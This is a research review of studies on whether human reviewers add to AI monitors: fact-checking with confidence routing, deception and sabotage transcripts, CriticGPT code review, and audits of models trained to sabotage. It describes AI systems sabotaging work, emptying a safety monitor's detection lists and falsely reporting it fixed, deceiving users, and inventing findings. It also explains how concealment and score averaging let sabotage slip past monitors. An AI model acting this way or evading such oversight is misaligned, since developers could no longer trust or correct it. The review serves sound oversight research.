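A third round suggests that the 2 points gained since the first round of routing came more from experience than from the evidence, as many of these reviewers may have done the task before. The researchers collected new judgments on all 1,918 sentences, some without help and some with one of three kinds of help. Unassisted reviewers were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 unsure ones, they were right 74.1% of the time, slightly more often than reviewers with evidence had been in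 the second round.

The evidence made no significant difference to these more experienced reviewers. Showing them everything, including verdicts and confidence, lowered their accuracy on the 280 sentences from 74.1% to 70.0% (p = 0.004). The table gives overall accuracy with routing, based on majority votes.

| Help for reviewers in the third round | Accuracy with routing |
|---|---|
| None | 90.3% |
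| Search results and evidence | 90.5% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 89.3% |
| The same, plus reasoning, verdicts and confidence | 88.9% |

All four beat the AI alone, so routing still helped, but assistance no longer did. The researchers also tried other thresholds for each kind of help, and none made assistance clearly worthwhile. Reviewers who already know how to find the relevant sources presumably gain little from an AI that finds them, and they have more to lose by deferring to it because their own judgments are more often right.

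The improvement may not be entirely due to practice, because people chose whether to come back, and those who were good at the task may have been more likely to. Either way, a display that helps newly hired reviewers may do nothing for experienced ones, or make them worse, so the developer has to repeat the test as the team changes.

A learning-to-defer system that treats reviewers' skill as fixed would have the same problem. If it were trained on the first round, it would send people too few sentences by the third round.

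### Measuring one curve instead of testing every design

The DeepMind team compared displays by trying them one at a time. There are far too many possible designs to test them all, since a developer can vary both which cases go to people and how much of the AI's opinion they see. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, offer a shortcut. (Two of the three also worked on the chest X-ray experiment.)

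Suppose a calibrated AI gives a statement a probability x of being true. If the AI decides alone, it picks the likelier answer and is right with probability max(x, 1 − x). At x = 90% it is right nine times in ten, and at x = 50% it is guessing. Now let V(x) be the probability that a person who has been told x judges the statement correctly. The best division of labour compares the two at each value of x:

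- let the AI decide where max(x, 1 − x) is higher than V(x)
- let a person decide where V(x) is higher.

A perfectly rational person would never do worse than the AI's probability, because they could always follow it. V(x) would then be at least max(x, 1 − x) everywhere, and the only reason to automate would be to save time. Automation improves accuracy only if people respond badly to the AI's output.

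How much to tell people also depends on the shape of the curve. If the curve is convex (bending upwards towards both ends), people do best on average when they see the AI's exact probability. If it bends the other way somewhere, for example because people stop trying when the AI sounds sure, a vaguer message can be better.

The method relies on the assumption that people's accuracy depends only on the probability they see, not on the wording or on how the developer selected the cases. If that holds, the economists can measure V(x) once and calculate how well any other design would work.

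In the experiment, 1,501 American adults each judged 30 statements drawn from a database of about 42,000 sentences based on Wikipedia. About 65% of the statements were true. The AI was OpenAI's GPT-4o, and the researchers converted its raw scores into calibrated probabilities by checking how often statements with each score were true. Participants saw the probability, could search the web, earned 35 cents for each correct answer, and learned after each statement whether it was true.

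On average, people who saw the AI's probability were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%. But whether they did better than the AI depended on how confident it was. When the AI gave a probability of 50%, people were right 62% of the time, which is better than guessing. When the probability was below 33% or above 69%, they would have been right more often if they had followed the AI.

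### Why assistance added so little

The economists used this curve to choose designs for a second experiment. They published their choice in *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024) before running the experiment. Two thousand new participants each judged eight statements under each of five arrangements. The table also shows the AI alone for comparison. Reviewer time is averaged over all statements, including those the AI decided without a person.

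| Arrangement | Accuracy | Reviewer time per statement |
|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 73.3% | none |
| People alone | 68.9% | 48 seconds |
| People see the AI's exact probability | 72.3% | 45 seconds |
| People see one of three probability levels | 72.5% | 45 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest without help | 74.7% | 16 seconds |
| AI decides confident cases, people judge the rest with its probability | 74.9% | 20 seconds |

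Assisted review matched the pattern in the pooled experiments. Seeing the AI's probability made people 3.5 points more accurate than they were alone, which is augmentation, but they still did slightly worse than the AI alone. Routing produced synergy, and its best version was 1.6 points more accurate than the AI alone. Nearly all of that gain came from dividing the cases between people and the AI. Showing people the AI's probability on the cases they received added only 0.2 points, which could easily be chance (p = 0.44).

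This happens because an AI's advice is rarely both informative and better combined with a person's judgment than acted on directly. When the AI is confident, its opinion is valuable, but people don't make full use of it, so it is better to let the AI decide. When the AI is unsure, its opinion contains little information, so it hardly matters whether people see it.

Agarwal and colleagues tested whether combining the AI's and people's judgments in a more complex way would have done better than routing. They fitted a statistical model that used both the AI's probability and each person's stated probability, and chose the likelier answer. It reached 75.3%, compared with 74.9% from routing, so on this task there was almost nothing left to gain from merging the two opinions on each case.

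Participants made two mistakes when they had the AI's help. They put in less effort when the AI's probability was more certain, spending about 40% less time on a statement when it was 100% than when it was 50%. This made their judgment only slightly worse. The more serious mistake was overconfidence, as 29% of the statements they called definitely false were true. The economists estimate that eliminating this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while getting people to give the AI's probability its proper weight would have added only 0.1.

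The radiologists in the chest X-ray experiment had the opposite problem. They gave the AI too little weight but weren't overconfident in themselves. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that professionals may know their own abilities but distrust outside advice, while amateurs listen to advice but overrate themselves. If so, telling reviewers how reliable a monitor is might help experts more than crowdworkers.

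People made opposite errors in the two fact-checking studies, but in both they failed to adjust their trust enough to how reliable the AI was on the case in front of them. DeepMind's reviewers followed the AI too much when they were shown reasoned arguments on cases where it was often wrong. The economists' participants, who were shown only a number, followed the AI too little, and they ignored it mainly on cases where it was usually right.

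When the economists used the curve from the first experiment, all of its predictions were within 1.6 points of the results. The largest miss was for people working alone, who did better than predicted, probably because statements that the AI is confident about are also easier for people. A method like this could be less work for a developer than testing every arrangement. It would require records of how often reviewers were right at each level of the monitor's score, on cases with known answers.

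The AI in this experiment couldn't search the web, but the participants could, and they reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. A current AI checker could therefore look up some of the information people contributed. In an August 2026 revision of the paper, Agarwal and colleagues recalculated the best design with OpenAI's much newer GPT-5.6 Sol in place of GPT-4o. The best design still sent a substantial share of statements to people, though far fewer than before, and was only negligibly better than letting the AI decide everything.

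That calculation reuses the human results from 2024 and involved no new participants. It may overestimate how accurate people would be on the statements that are still difficult for a stronger AI, since those statements are probably harder for people too.

### From honest errors to misbehaviour

These experiments are the best evidence so far that people who perform worse than an AI can still improve on its results. But several conditions that made this possible may be missing when the AI being checked is an agent that has sabotaged something.

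The choice of threshold is probably the least serious problem. DeepMind's researchers picked 0.62 because it gave one of the highest accuracies on the same 1,918 sentences they used to report the result, which makes the gain look larger than it would be on new data. But a range of thresholds below 0.74 also beat the AI alone, and 0.62 worked again with the third round's reviewers, though this was only a partial test because the sentences and the AI's verdicts hadn't changed. The economists avoided the problem by choosing their cut-offs in one experiment and testing them in another, and routing still helped.

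Xu and colleagues also tested their thresholds on separate data, and they gained only 0.4 points from routing. The separate test may explain the small gain, but so may their reviewers' low accuracy relative to the AI. On questions that called for a web search, the AI was right 86.7% of the time and the human majority 69.4%. That gap is more than twice as large as DeepMind's, so the reviewers could add less.

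A bigger difference is that false statements were common in these experiments, making up about 35% of the economists' set, while real sabotage may be a tiny fraction of what agents do. In that case, a rule that sends people only the cases where the monitor is unsure can miss much of the sabotage, even if the monitor is perfectly calibrated. Suppose 100 of 10,000 cases are sabotage, and a perfectly calibrated monitor gives 8,000 of the 10,000 a 0.5% chance of being sabotage. Then 40 of those 8,000 are sabotage, which is 40% of the total. The rule would never send these 40 to people, because the monitor rates each one 99.5% likely to be harmless.

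The fact-checking studies chose their thresholds to maximise accuracy, and neither reports whether routing raised the catch rate at a fixed false-alarm rate. A developer who cares more about misses than about false alarms would have to send reviewers cases with a much lower chance of being bad, and pay for many more hours of review. But paying for more review can at least partly make up for the rarity of bad cases, as long as they tend to score higher than harmless ones.

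Deliberate concealment matters most because it threatens that last condition. DeepMind's checker had low confidence mainly when its repeated runs gave different verdicts, and nobody had written the sentences to make those runs agree. An agent that hides sabotage tries to make its actions look ordinary. If it succeeds, every run of the monitor will classify the case as harmless, and more runs won't help.

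Routing depends on the AI's confidence to find the cases where people are better than the AI. Suppose DeepMind's checker had been just as accurate, but its confidence had been unrelated to whether its verdicts were right. The 280 sentences sent to people would then have been no different from the rest. People would have got 80.6% of them right and the AI 87.7%, so routing would have lowered overall accuracy by 1 point, to about 86.7%, instead of raising it by 1.6 points. Xu and colleagues found this problem on deception tasks, where an AI's confidence was no better than chance at separating its right answers from its wrong ones.

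Concealment could also make quotations less useful, and they were the one kind of help that didn't mislead new reviewers. In DeepMind's experiment, the quotations came from web pages that the chatbot hadn't written, and a program confirmed that the AI had copied them exactly. Much of the evidence about an agent, however, comes from the agent itself, including its explanations and its reports of what it did. System logs that the agent can't edit are more like those web pages, although even an accurate log may not show why the agent acted.

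Before relying on routing, a developer can check the most important condition, that the monitor is less confident when it is wrong. On staged cases with known answers, the developer can compare the monitor's confidence on the sabotage it caught with its confidence on the sabotage it missed. If it was just as confident when it was wrong, the developer can't use its uncertainty to choose cases for human review and would need another criterion, such as how much damage the agent could have done with the access it had.

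## Experiments on detecting deception, sabotage and faulty code

Routing by confidence raised accuracy in the fact-checking experiments. Xu and colleagues tried the same method on a wider range of tasks, and it did not raise accuracy on those where the transcripts show an AI system deceiving a user or sabotaging its own work.

### A study across nine sources

The study used 1,886 items from nine existing collections. Six test knowledge, reasoning, fact-finding or reading comprehension, and the other three contain transcripts of AI systems that may be acting deceptively. The 420 participants were online workers, not experts in the subjects. Each answered about 18 items in just under an hour, and three to five people answered each item. The AI, a small OpenAI model called GPT-5-mini, answered each item 20 times, and the researchers used its most common answer.

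The researchers left one collection of factual questions out of the routing tests because GPT-5-mini answered 98.3% of them correctly. They chose confidence thresholds on 40% of the remaining items and tested them on the other 952. GPT-5-mini alone was right on 68.9% of these, and the best routing rules were right on 69.3%, a gain of four items. Three of those were web-search questions from a single collection, where accuracy rose from 86.7% to 88.3%. That rise is about the same size as the gain in Google DeepMind's first fact-checking experiment, but a difference of three items could easily be luck.

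People were right and the AI wrong on only 85 of the 952 items (8.9%), so even a perfect router would have reached 77.8% accuracy. The actual rule sent people nine of those 85 items. On the other 76, the AI's confidence averaged 70%, too high for the rule to pass them on. The researchers also tried every possible threshold on the test items themselves, and the best would have reached only 69.5%, because the AI's confidence didn't indicate where people could help.

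### What the deception transcripts contain

For the three deception collections, participants read a transcript and said whether the AI assistant's behaviour was suspicious. The researchers had removed the AI's secret instructions and its private reasoning. They found that leaving the reasoning in would have made the task too easy for both people and AI.

Hidden Agenda comes from Google DeepMind's tests of dangerous capabilities. People chat with an AI tutor secretly instructed to get them to do something, such as click a suspicious link or run code they can't read. The deceptive transcripts are those where the person did what the tutor wanted. For the harmless transcripts, Xu and colleagues kept the opening of a real conversation and had another model, GPT-4o-mini, write the rest without a hidden aim.

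Web of Lies, also from Google DeepMind, consists of conversations about factual questions in which the assistant is either honest or told to defend a wrong answer. A transcript counts as deceptive if the person talking to a dishonest assistant gave up a correct answer or became much less confident in it.

Of the three, SHADE-Arena most closely resembles monitoring agents at work. An agent carries out an ordinary task, such as organising emails or managing accounts, and may also carry out a harmful side task, such as leaking private information. A transcript counts as deceptive if the agent completed both tasks, and as harmless if it completed only the ordinary one.

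| Collection | Deceptive transcripts | Human majority right | AI right | At least one of them right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden Agenda | 64 of 100 | 83.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |
| SHADE-Arena | 71 of 106 | 42.2% | 57.8% | 79.7% |
| Web of Lies | 67 of 100 | 73.3% | 81.7% | 93.3% |

The percentages come from the test portions, which have only 60 to 64 transcripts each. People did better than the AI on only one collection in the study, Hidden Agenda, where they judged 50 transcripts correctly and the AI judged 49 correctly.

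Both did badly on SHADE-Arena. Two thirds of its transcripts are deceptive, so calling every transcript suspicious would be right about 67% of the time. People probably flagged too few, since flagging about a quarter of the transcripts at random would also score around 42%. Another part of the study, which showed people the AI's two most likely answers, also suggests this. Seeing those answers corrected the majority's wrong answer on six deception transcripts, all of which were truly deceptive. People had apparently seen nothing wrong until the AI's answers made them look again.

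A developer can't tell from these scores how useful the reviewers would be, because Xu and colleagues report accuracy rather than catch rates. A score of 42% on SHADE-Arena could mean that people caught 20% of the sabotage with a 13% false-alarm rate, or that they caught 40% with a 53% false-alarm rate. Their flags would be weak evidence of sabotage in the first case, but in the second they would have flagged harmless transcripts more often than sabotaged ones.

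Some of the apparent errors may come from how the researchers labelled the transcripts. An agent that attempted the harmful side task and failed would count as harmless, so a reviewer who noticed the attempt would be marked wrong. In Hidden Agenda, a different model wrote most of each harmless transcript, and people or the AI may have noticed its style.

### Did people catch what the AI missed?

The last column of the table gives the accuracy of a perfect router, which would always pick the correct verdict when the AI and the human majority disagreed. On SHADE-Arena, it would have been right on 79.7% of the 64 test transcripts, 22 points more than the AI alone. The AI was wrong on 27 transcripts, and the human majority was right on 14 of those.

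But the question has only two possible answers, so random guessing would be right on about half of the AI's errors, or 13 or 14 of the 27. Across all three collections, people were right on 28 of the AI's 49 errors, and guessing would be right on 24 or 25. Most of the apparent room for improvement could therefore come from guessing, which can't help a developer who doesn't know which verdicts are wrong.

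People and the AI caught different kinds of cases, which is better evidence that people add something. Xu and colleagues read through the disagreements on Hidden Agenda and found that people caught social manipulation, such as steering a conversation towards a researcher's email address, while the AI caught technical threats, such as suspicious links presented as learning materials. On SHADE-Arena, people caught behaviour that resembles everyday fraud, including manipulation on social media and inappropriate emails, while the AI caught sabotage within routine operations, such as allocating the wrong amount of money, which a reviewer can find only by checking each action against the instructions.

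This suggests sending suspected manipulation to people and technical cases to the monitor, regardless of the monitor's confidence. However, the researchers noticed the pattern after seeing the results and haven't tested it on new transcripts. On Hidden Agenda, it is based on 13 disagreements. It may also reflect who the participants were, since security engineers would probably recognise a suspicious link more often than online workers do.

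### Why confidence was no guide

One way to test a confidence signal is to pick a right answer and a wrong answer at random and see how often the right one has the higher confidence. A perfect signal scores 100% and a useless one 50%. (Researchers call this measure the AUROC and usually write it as a number between 0 and 1.) On a sample from all the tasks, the best measure of GPT-5-mini's confidence scored 81%. On the deception transcripts, Xu and colleagues tried 39 ways of measuring or adjusting confidence, and the best scored 52%.

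Recalibrating the AI can't solve this. An AI that is right on 77% of transcripts and reports 77% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but a router can't use that confidence to tell which transcripts the AI is more likely to get wrong.

The researchers had set aside the items on which GPT-5-mini was least confident, to see whether people could help. These included 17 of the deception test transcripts. GPT-5-mini got 14 of the 17 right (82%), compared with 73% of all the deception test transcripts. Unassisted people got nine of the 17 right. With so few transcripts the exact figures mean little, but giving these cases to people would have made the results worse.

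Seeing the AI's two most likely answers helped people get 13 of the 17 right, still one fewer than the AI got alone. On the low-confidence items from all the tasks, people were only somewhat selective, adopting the AI's suggestion 77% of the time when it was right and 61% of the time when it was wrong.

### How splitting the task lost the question

Another approach broke each item into smaller questions. GPT-5-mini wrote and answered these questions, and a person had to answer any on which its confidence was below 80%. GPT-5-mini then combined all the answers into a final one. People using this method did better than unassisted people on reading comprehension and web-search questions, but every final answer on the 17 deception transcripts was wrong.

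Random guessing gets about half of yes-or-no questions right, so a score of 0% points to a fault in the method. The subtasks covered the topic of the conversation but not whether the assistant was behaving suspiciously. In one transcript, a tutor discussed gardening while trying to get the user to click a malicious link. GPT-5-mini divided this into ten subtasks on gardening, including how to remove weeds and keep cats away. In another, an agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account. GPT-5-mini wrote 14 subtasks on topics such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks, answered them all itself and passed none to a person.

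The 0% is therefore almost no evidence about whether people can detect deception, because only 2% of the SHADE-Arena subtasks and 4% of the Hidden Agenda subtasks reached a person. The same problem could occur wherever an AI prepares material for human reviewers. A summary of a flagged transcript may accurately describe what the agent was working on but omit the one odd action. Xu and colleagues suggest showing people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted and asking whether each part seems suspicious, but they haven't tested this.

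### How far the results can be trusted

The study was too small to reliably detect a gain of 0.4 points. If routing adds that much, an experiment of this size would find a statistically significant difference 5.4% of the time, barely more than the 5% expected if routing made no difference. The result is compatible with no gain or with one somewhat larger than 0.4 points.

The participants spent about three minutes on each item, which is little time to check an agent's actions one by one. Experts with more time might have done much better on SHADE-Arena. Participants could also use the internet and AI tools, as long as they didn't rely on AI alone, so some of the "human" answers may have come partly from AI. The results for AI are just as uncertain, because the researchers tested only GPT-5-mini and far stronger models are now available. A stronger monitor would probably leave people fewer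 errors to correct, but its confidence might also better indicate where those errors are.

### CriticGPT: people, an AI critic and both together

Code review makes it easier to know the right answer, because researchers can plant a bug and record where it is. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) compared people, an AI critic, and the two together on code that ChatGPT had written. The critic was CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to quote faulty passages and explain what was wrong. OpenAI wanted CriticGPT to help the contractors whose ratings were used to train ChatGPT. The models are long out of date, but the study is still useful because it compared all three conditions.

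The researchers used two kinds of bug. For the first, contractors inserted a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and were supposed to check that an AI critic missed it in at least one of three attempts. The second kind occurred naturally, in answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear problem. Both kinds biased the comparison between people and AI, because contractors chose the inserted bugs partly for being ones an AI could miss, and a person had already found all the natural ones.

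The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each piece of code. They could run the code and look things up. Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT prompted to act as a critic still caught far more of the inserted bugs than the reviewers did. According to McAleese and colleagues, the main reason was that unassisted people wrote shorter reviews with fewer comments. Reviewers also sometimes didn't know a particular software library, and some bugs were hard to spot.

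In the combined condition, reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Other contractors then graded all the reviews without knowing who had written them. The table summarizes the results.

| Reviewer | Serious problems covered | Invented bugs and trivial complaints |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | Fewest | Fewest |
| CriticGPT alone | More | Most |
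| People with CriticGPT | About as many as CriticGPT alone | In between |

People using CriticGPT wrote more thorough reviews than people working alone, but their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's own. They contributed by removing some of CriticGPT's false claims. They often deleted comments and seldom added any, so they acted much like reviewers who check what a monitor escalates to them.

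Whether that amounts to synergy depends on what CriticGPT could have done by itself with fewer false claims. Longer reviews catch more bugs but also invent more, and OpenAI could adjust this balance. CriticGPT drafted 28 candidate reviews for each piece of code, and OpenAI's software chose the one with the highest value of

predicted quality + bonus × number of comments.

A larger bonus favours longer reviews, so it works like a lower threshold on a monitor. McAleese and colleagues tried several bonuses and plotted how thorough the reviews were against how often they contained false or trivial claims. The human-AI team beat this curve, writing more thorough reviews than the AI alone at the same rate of such claims. A fair test of synergy needs this kind of comparison. *Reliable Weak-to-Strong Monitoring of LLM Agents* (Kale, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar benefit in monitoring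 agents, where sending human reviewers only pre-flagged cases raised the catch rate by about 15% at a 1% false-alarm rate.

The CriticGPT result has some weaknesses. The graders came from the same pool of contractors as the reviewers, and they often disagreed about whether a complaint was trivial or a review was thorough. The main comparisons used only code with a known bug, so they don't show how often each kind of reviewer would raise false alarms about correct code.

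The advantage also disappears in the graders' overall preferences. On natural bugs, they preferred CriticGPT's reviews to those of unassisted people 62.8% of the time, and the team's reviews to those of unassisted people 60.4% of the time. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) highlights the second figure, reporting that people with CriticGPT outperform those without it 60% of the time. This shows that CriticGPT helps people review code, but by the same measure it did at least as well without them.

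### When critiques helped and when they didn't

OpenAI also tried CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that a contractor had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't about code. If CriticGPT reported a problem, a person reviewed the answer again with the critique. In 24% of these cases, the person agreed that there was a problem serious enough to lower the rating substantially. When second reviewers looked at "flawless" answers without a critique, they rated only 6% that poorly.

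This suggests that an AI can find errors that one human reviewer has passed, and that people can then judge which of the reported errors are real. But the two percentages aren't directly comparable, because the first covers only answers that CriticGPT had criticised. There was also no independent answer key. Some people may have agreed with a critique because it was persuasive, and OpenAI acknowledges that reviewers sometimes make mistakes after reading about a nonexistent bug.

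One experiment did have an independent answer key. Contractors saw two solutions to a hard programming-competition problem, one that passed the official tests and one that failed, and had 20 minutes to choose the right one without running any code. Critiques of both solutions didn't significantly help them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the critic had too little computing time, because they had generated many solutions to find suitable pairs but gave the critic only one attempt at each. The result shows that people may like a critique without becoming better at judging the code, but it doesn't rule out that critiques can help on hard code, since this was an early version of the critic.

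### Code review since 2024

The code in the CriticGPT study was short and could be reviewed without looking through several files. OpenAI's newer reviewer can read a whole code repository and run the code. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2025) found in *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* that this access helped a model catch more critical problems and raise fewer false alarms. By October 2025, the system was reviewing more than 100,000 proposed code changes a day from outside the company.

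OpenAI designed this reviewer to avoid false alarms even if it misses some bugs, because programmers stop using a tool that wastes their time. Trębacz and colleagues express the aim as maximising

P(correct) × cost saved − cost of checking − P(incorrect) × cost of a false alarm.

If a missed bug would take 60 minutes to deal with later, checking a comment takes 5, and a false alarm wastes another 10, the reviewer should report a suspected bug when it is more than about 21% likely to be real. For sabotage that would take 6,000 minutes to repair, the cut-off would fall to 0.25%. A tool tuned for everyday bugs may therefore not report possible problems that a developer worried about sabotage would want a person to see.

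Programmers at OpenAI changed their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. This is only a rough measure of the reviewer's precision, because a programmer can ignore a correct comment or act on a wrong one. It also isn't a catch rate, because nobody knows how many bugs both the reviewer and the programmers missed. OpenAI separately tested how many known bugs the reviewer could find again, but the test included only bugs that people had confirmed. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start treating a review with no comments as proof that the code is safe.

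In *GitHub's Copilot Code Review*, Amro and Alalfi (2025) tested GitHub's AI reviewer on code with known security flaws. It often missed critical ones, including flaws that let an attacker insert database commands, and commented mostly on minor matters such as style and typos. A human security reviewer could add a lot to a tool like that, but the study didn't test the two together, and stronger AI reviewers would leave less for the person to find.

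People may keep an advantage where the code alone doesn't contain enough information. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) describes a very small test in which Claude found all five textbook bugs in five short programs. When the code broke a field's unwritten rule, such as how insurers divide up a yearly premium, AI reviewers' detection rates ranged from 0% to 100%, depending on the field and the model. Somebody who works in insurance might see the mistake immediately. The developer could also write the rule down and give it to the AI, and then the person would be needed only once, not for every review.

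Showing reviewers AI output can also slow them down. *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025) describes randomised trials in which some reviewers saw AI-written patches based on their own comments. Their reviews took longer because they felt responsible for checking the patches as well as the original code. The delay disappeared when the software collapsed the patches for reviewers and showed them only to the code's author. The trials measured review time but not bugs caught, so the extra checking may have been worthwhile.

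Programmers interviewed for *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) hoped AI would find faults that people overlook, such as race conditions, which appear only when two processes run in an unlucky order. They also worried that false alarms would distract them from real problems. Interviews can't show which effect is larger.

Egli and Balebako (2026), in *How to Compare the Security of Code Written by Humans*, point out that researchers lack a standard way to compare people, AI and the two together on code security. They offer software that runs all three conditions and records timing and prompts, but it is designed for studies of writing code, not reviewing it. *Helpful or Harmful?* (2026) describes a planned experiment on how AI help affects people who repair security flaws. Hidden tests will check whether a repair removes the flaw or only passes the tests that participants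 can see. Studies of code review could use the same method instead of relying on other reviewers' opinions.

OpenAI has begun replacing some human checks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a second AI agent that approves or rejects a coding agent's requests to act outside its restricted workspace. Users previously had to approve each request, and some users approved commands they didn't understand. The AI reviewer rejected 90.3% of test requests in which an agent was about to do something damaging that its user hadn't asked for. It approved 99.1% of a sample of real requests that users had approved.

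No group of people judged the same test requests, so the 90.3% doesn't show whether the AI reviewer is better or worse than the users it replaced. The 99.1% also doesn't show that its approvals were right, because tired users may have approved some requests they should have refused. OpenAI could test this by mixing planted dangerous requests with ordinary ones and comparing the AI reviewer with attentive users, tired users, and users who see only the requests the AI would reject.

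## Staged audits and labelled records of agent behaviour

Before releasing a model, a developer has to reach a single verdict on it from thousands of transcripts. In January 2026, Anthropic reported a test of this kind of audit on three models it had trained to sabotage the company's work. An automated auditor working alone exposed one of them. With a person's help it exposed all three, mostly because the person recovered evidence that the auditor had found and then lost.

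### Three saboteurs and two benign models

*Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) used five versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5, all with inside knowledge of Anthropic. Two were benign. To make the other three, the researchers instructed a model to sabotage Anthropic's work, recorded its responses, and trained new models on those responses without the instructions. For one saboteur, the instructions were to do as much damage as possible; for the other two, they were to introduce subtle flaws, although these models also occasionally did something blatant. The researchers call all three "overt" because none was trained to hide from an audit.

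In one staged task, the most destructive saboteur had to repair a safety monitor that kept running out of memory. It emptied the lists of phrases the monitor used to detect deception and self-preservation, then reported that the monitor was fixed.

The audit was a lighter version of the one Anthropic runs before a release. An AI auditor called Petri put the five models through staged situations, starting from about 700 different instructions and producing about 2,100 transcripts. It scored each transcript for several kinds of bad behaviour, then produced average scores and a written summary for each model. Sam Bowman, one of the paper's authors, does similar work in Anthropic's real audits. Bowman had two hours to pick out the saboteurs without knowing which model was which.

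Bowman classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the benign models. Coin tosses would get all five right about 3% of the time, so the score alone isn't overwhelming evidence. The transcripts are more convincing, because Bowman found several examples of open sabotage for every saboteur and at most one worrying case for either benign model.

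Petri's own summary and average scores exposed only the most destructive saboteur. On those measures, the other two looked much like the benign models.

### How averaging hid the sabotage

Treutlein and colleagues found that Petri's scores and summaries for individual transcripts almost always flagged the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when Petri combined them.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose each model has 2,000 transcripts, scored from 1 to 10 for bad behaviour. An erratic but benign model averages 3. A saboteur behaves the same way, except that 20 of its transcripts contain blatant sabotage and score 10 instead of 3. These 20 raise its average by

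20 × (10 − 3) / 2,000 = 0.07 points.

If scores typically vary by 2.5 points, each average has a margin of error of about 0.11, so nobody could tell the two models apart by their averages. Sorting the transcripts by score would put the 20 at the top. Bowman did much the same, reading a selection of the highest-scoring transcripts. Petri's score for "bizarre" behaviour was especially useful for finding them.

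Similarly, Petri's notes on single transcripts described the sabotage, but its overall report on the two subtler saboteurs left out several clear examples, including explicit statements of intent.

The benign models made the audit harder because they misbehaved much more than the version of Sonnet 4.5 that Anthropic released. According to Treutlein and colleagues, Petri alone would have succeeded if the benign models had behaved as well as the released version. But the two benign models in this audit also scored significantly worse than that version. A developer using it as the standard could therefore tell from average scores that a model was unusually erratic, but not whether it was a saboteur.

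### Would better aggregation replace the person?

In the audit, an expert improved on Petri's summary, but a second AI told to read the 50 highest-scoring transcripts might have done just as well. Sorting transcripts by score doesn't require a person, and the audit didn't test a second AI as the reader.

A simpler fix, flagging any model whose worst transcript scores above some threshold, could easily have flagged a benign model. In one transcript, a benign model acting as a monitor gave a clearly false and misleading report. Bowman looked for more examples, couldn't substantiate any, and kept the estimate below 50%. An automated replacement would have to follow up in the same way.

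AI auditors perform better when their work is combined more effectively. In *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents*, pooling the findings of many parallel AI investigators raised the success rate on one auditing game from 13% to 42%. The investigators had been finding useful evidence, but single runs didn't bring it together.

Training an AI to report what matters is hard, though. Rosu and Wang (2026), in *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, first rewarded AI auditors for worrying findings, and then for correctly judging models with planted behaviours. The auditors learned to manufacture alarming findings, or to state conclusions they hadn't established. Training worked better when a judge compared two investigations of the same model and chose the stronger one. The researchers also had to include harmless models in the training to keep false alarms low. With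 this method, Claude Haiku 4.5 matched the much larger Claude Opus 4.6 on their combined measure of audit quality.

A developer could therefore probably automate much of what Bowman did, apart from occasional checks on the automated reader.

It is unclear how far Bowman's success would carry over to other audits. There was only one auditor, an expert who knew the tools, and only five models. The saboteurs were also easier to catch than Treutlein and colleagues had planned, because they sabotaged some coding work that had nothing to do with Anthropic. Petri could read their private reasoning and make them continue sentences it had started, and both methods produced incriminating statements that a more realistic saboteur might not make.

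The lack of concealment matters most. A model whose only misbehaviour was errors that looked like honest mistakes might leave no incriminating transcript for a person to find. The auditor would then need to compare its average performance across many tasks, which would be more informative than its worst examples. Treutlein and colleagues say their automated auditors haven't done this kind of investigation effectively. A model that recognised the audit could also behave well until it was over. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening.

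### When the sabotage looks like poor research

A harder test, with human saboteurs, gave a less favourable result for human reviewers. Shenoy, Zang and colleagues (2026), in *Auditors Struggle to Catch Sabotage In End-to-End Transcripts of AI Safety Research*, had one expert researcher carry out ten small AI safety projects honestly. The researcher then repeated them, aiming for a false main conclusion each time, and produced 12 sabotaged versions. In one, the researcher left out a step that would have helped plant a hidden behaviour in a model, so the experiment wrongly suggested that planting it didn't work.

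Twenty-five people carried out 104 audits, each covering one project and lasting 90 minutes. They could read the code and logs, rerun experiments and use any AI agent released by 1 June 2026. They also received two audits by Claude Opus 4.8. The AI auditors they were compared with worked alone and couldn't run experiments.

The first column of figures gives the AUROC, which here is the share of random pairs in which the sabotaged project got a higher suspicion rating than the honest one (guessing would give 50%). The second gives the share of the 33 planted flaws that the average audit fully identified.

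| Auditor | Sabotaged project rated more suspicious | Flaws fully identified |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI help | 59% | 17% |
| GPT-6 Astra alone | 74% | 26% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 alone | 73% | 32% |

The people's 59% has an interval from 37% to 77%, so they may have done no better than guessing. They scored lower than the AI auditors, but that difference could be random variation. The people had several advantages, including feedback after every audit, and still show no sign of synergy. The comparison doesn't cleanly test what a person adds to a particular AI, because the people didn't have the same AI help as the models they were compared with.

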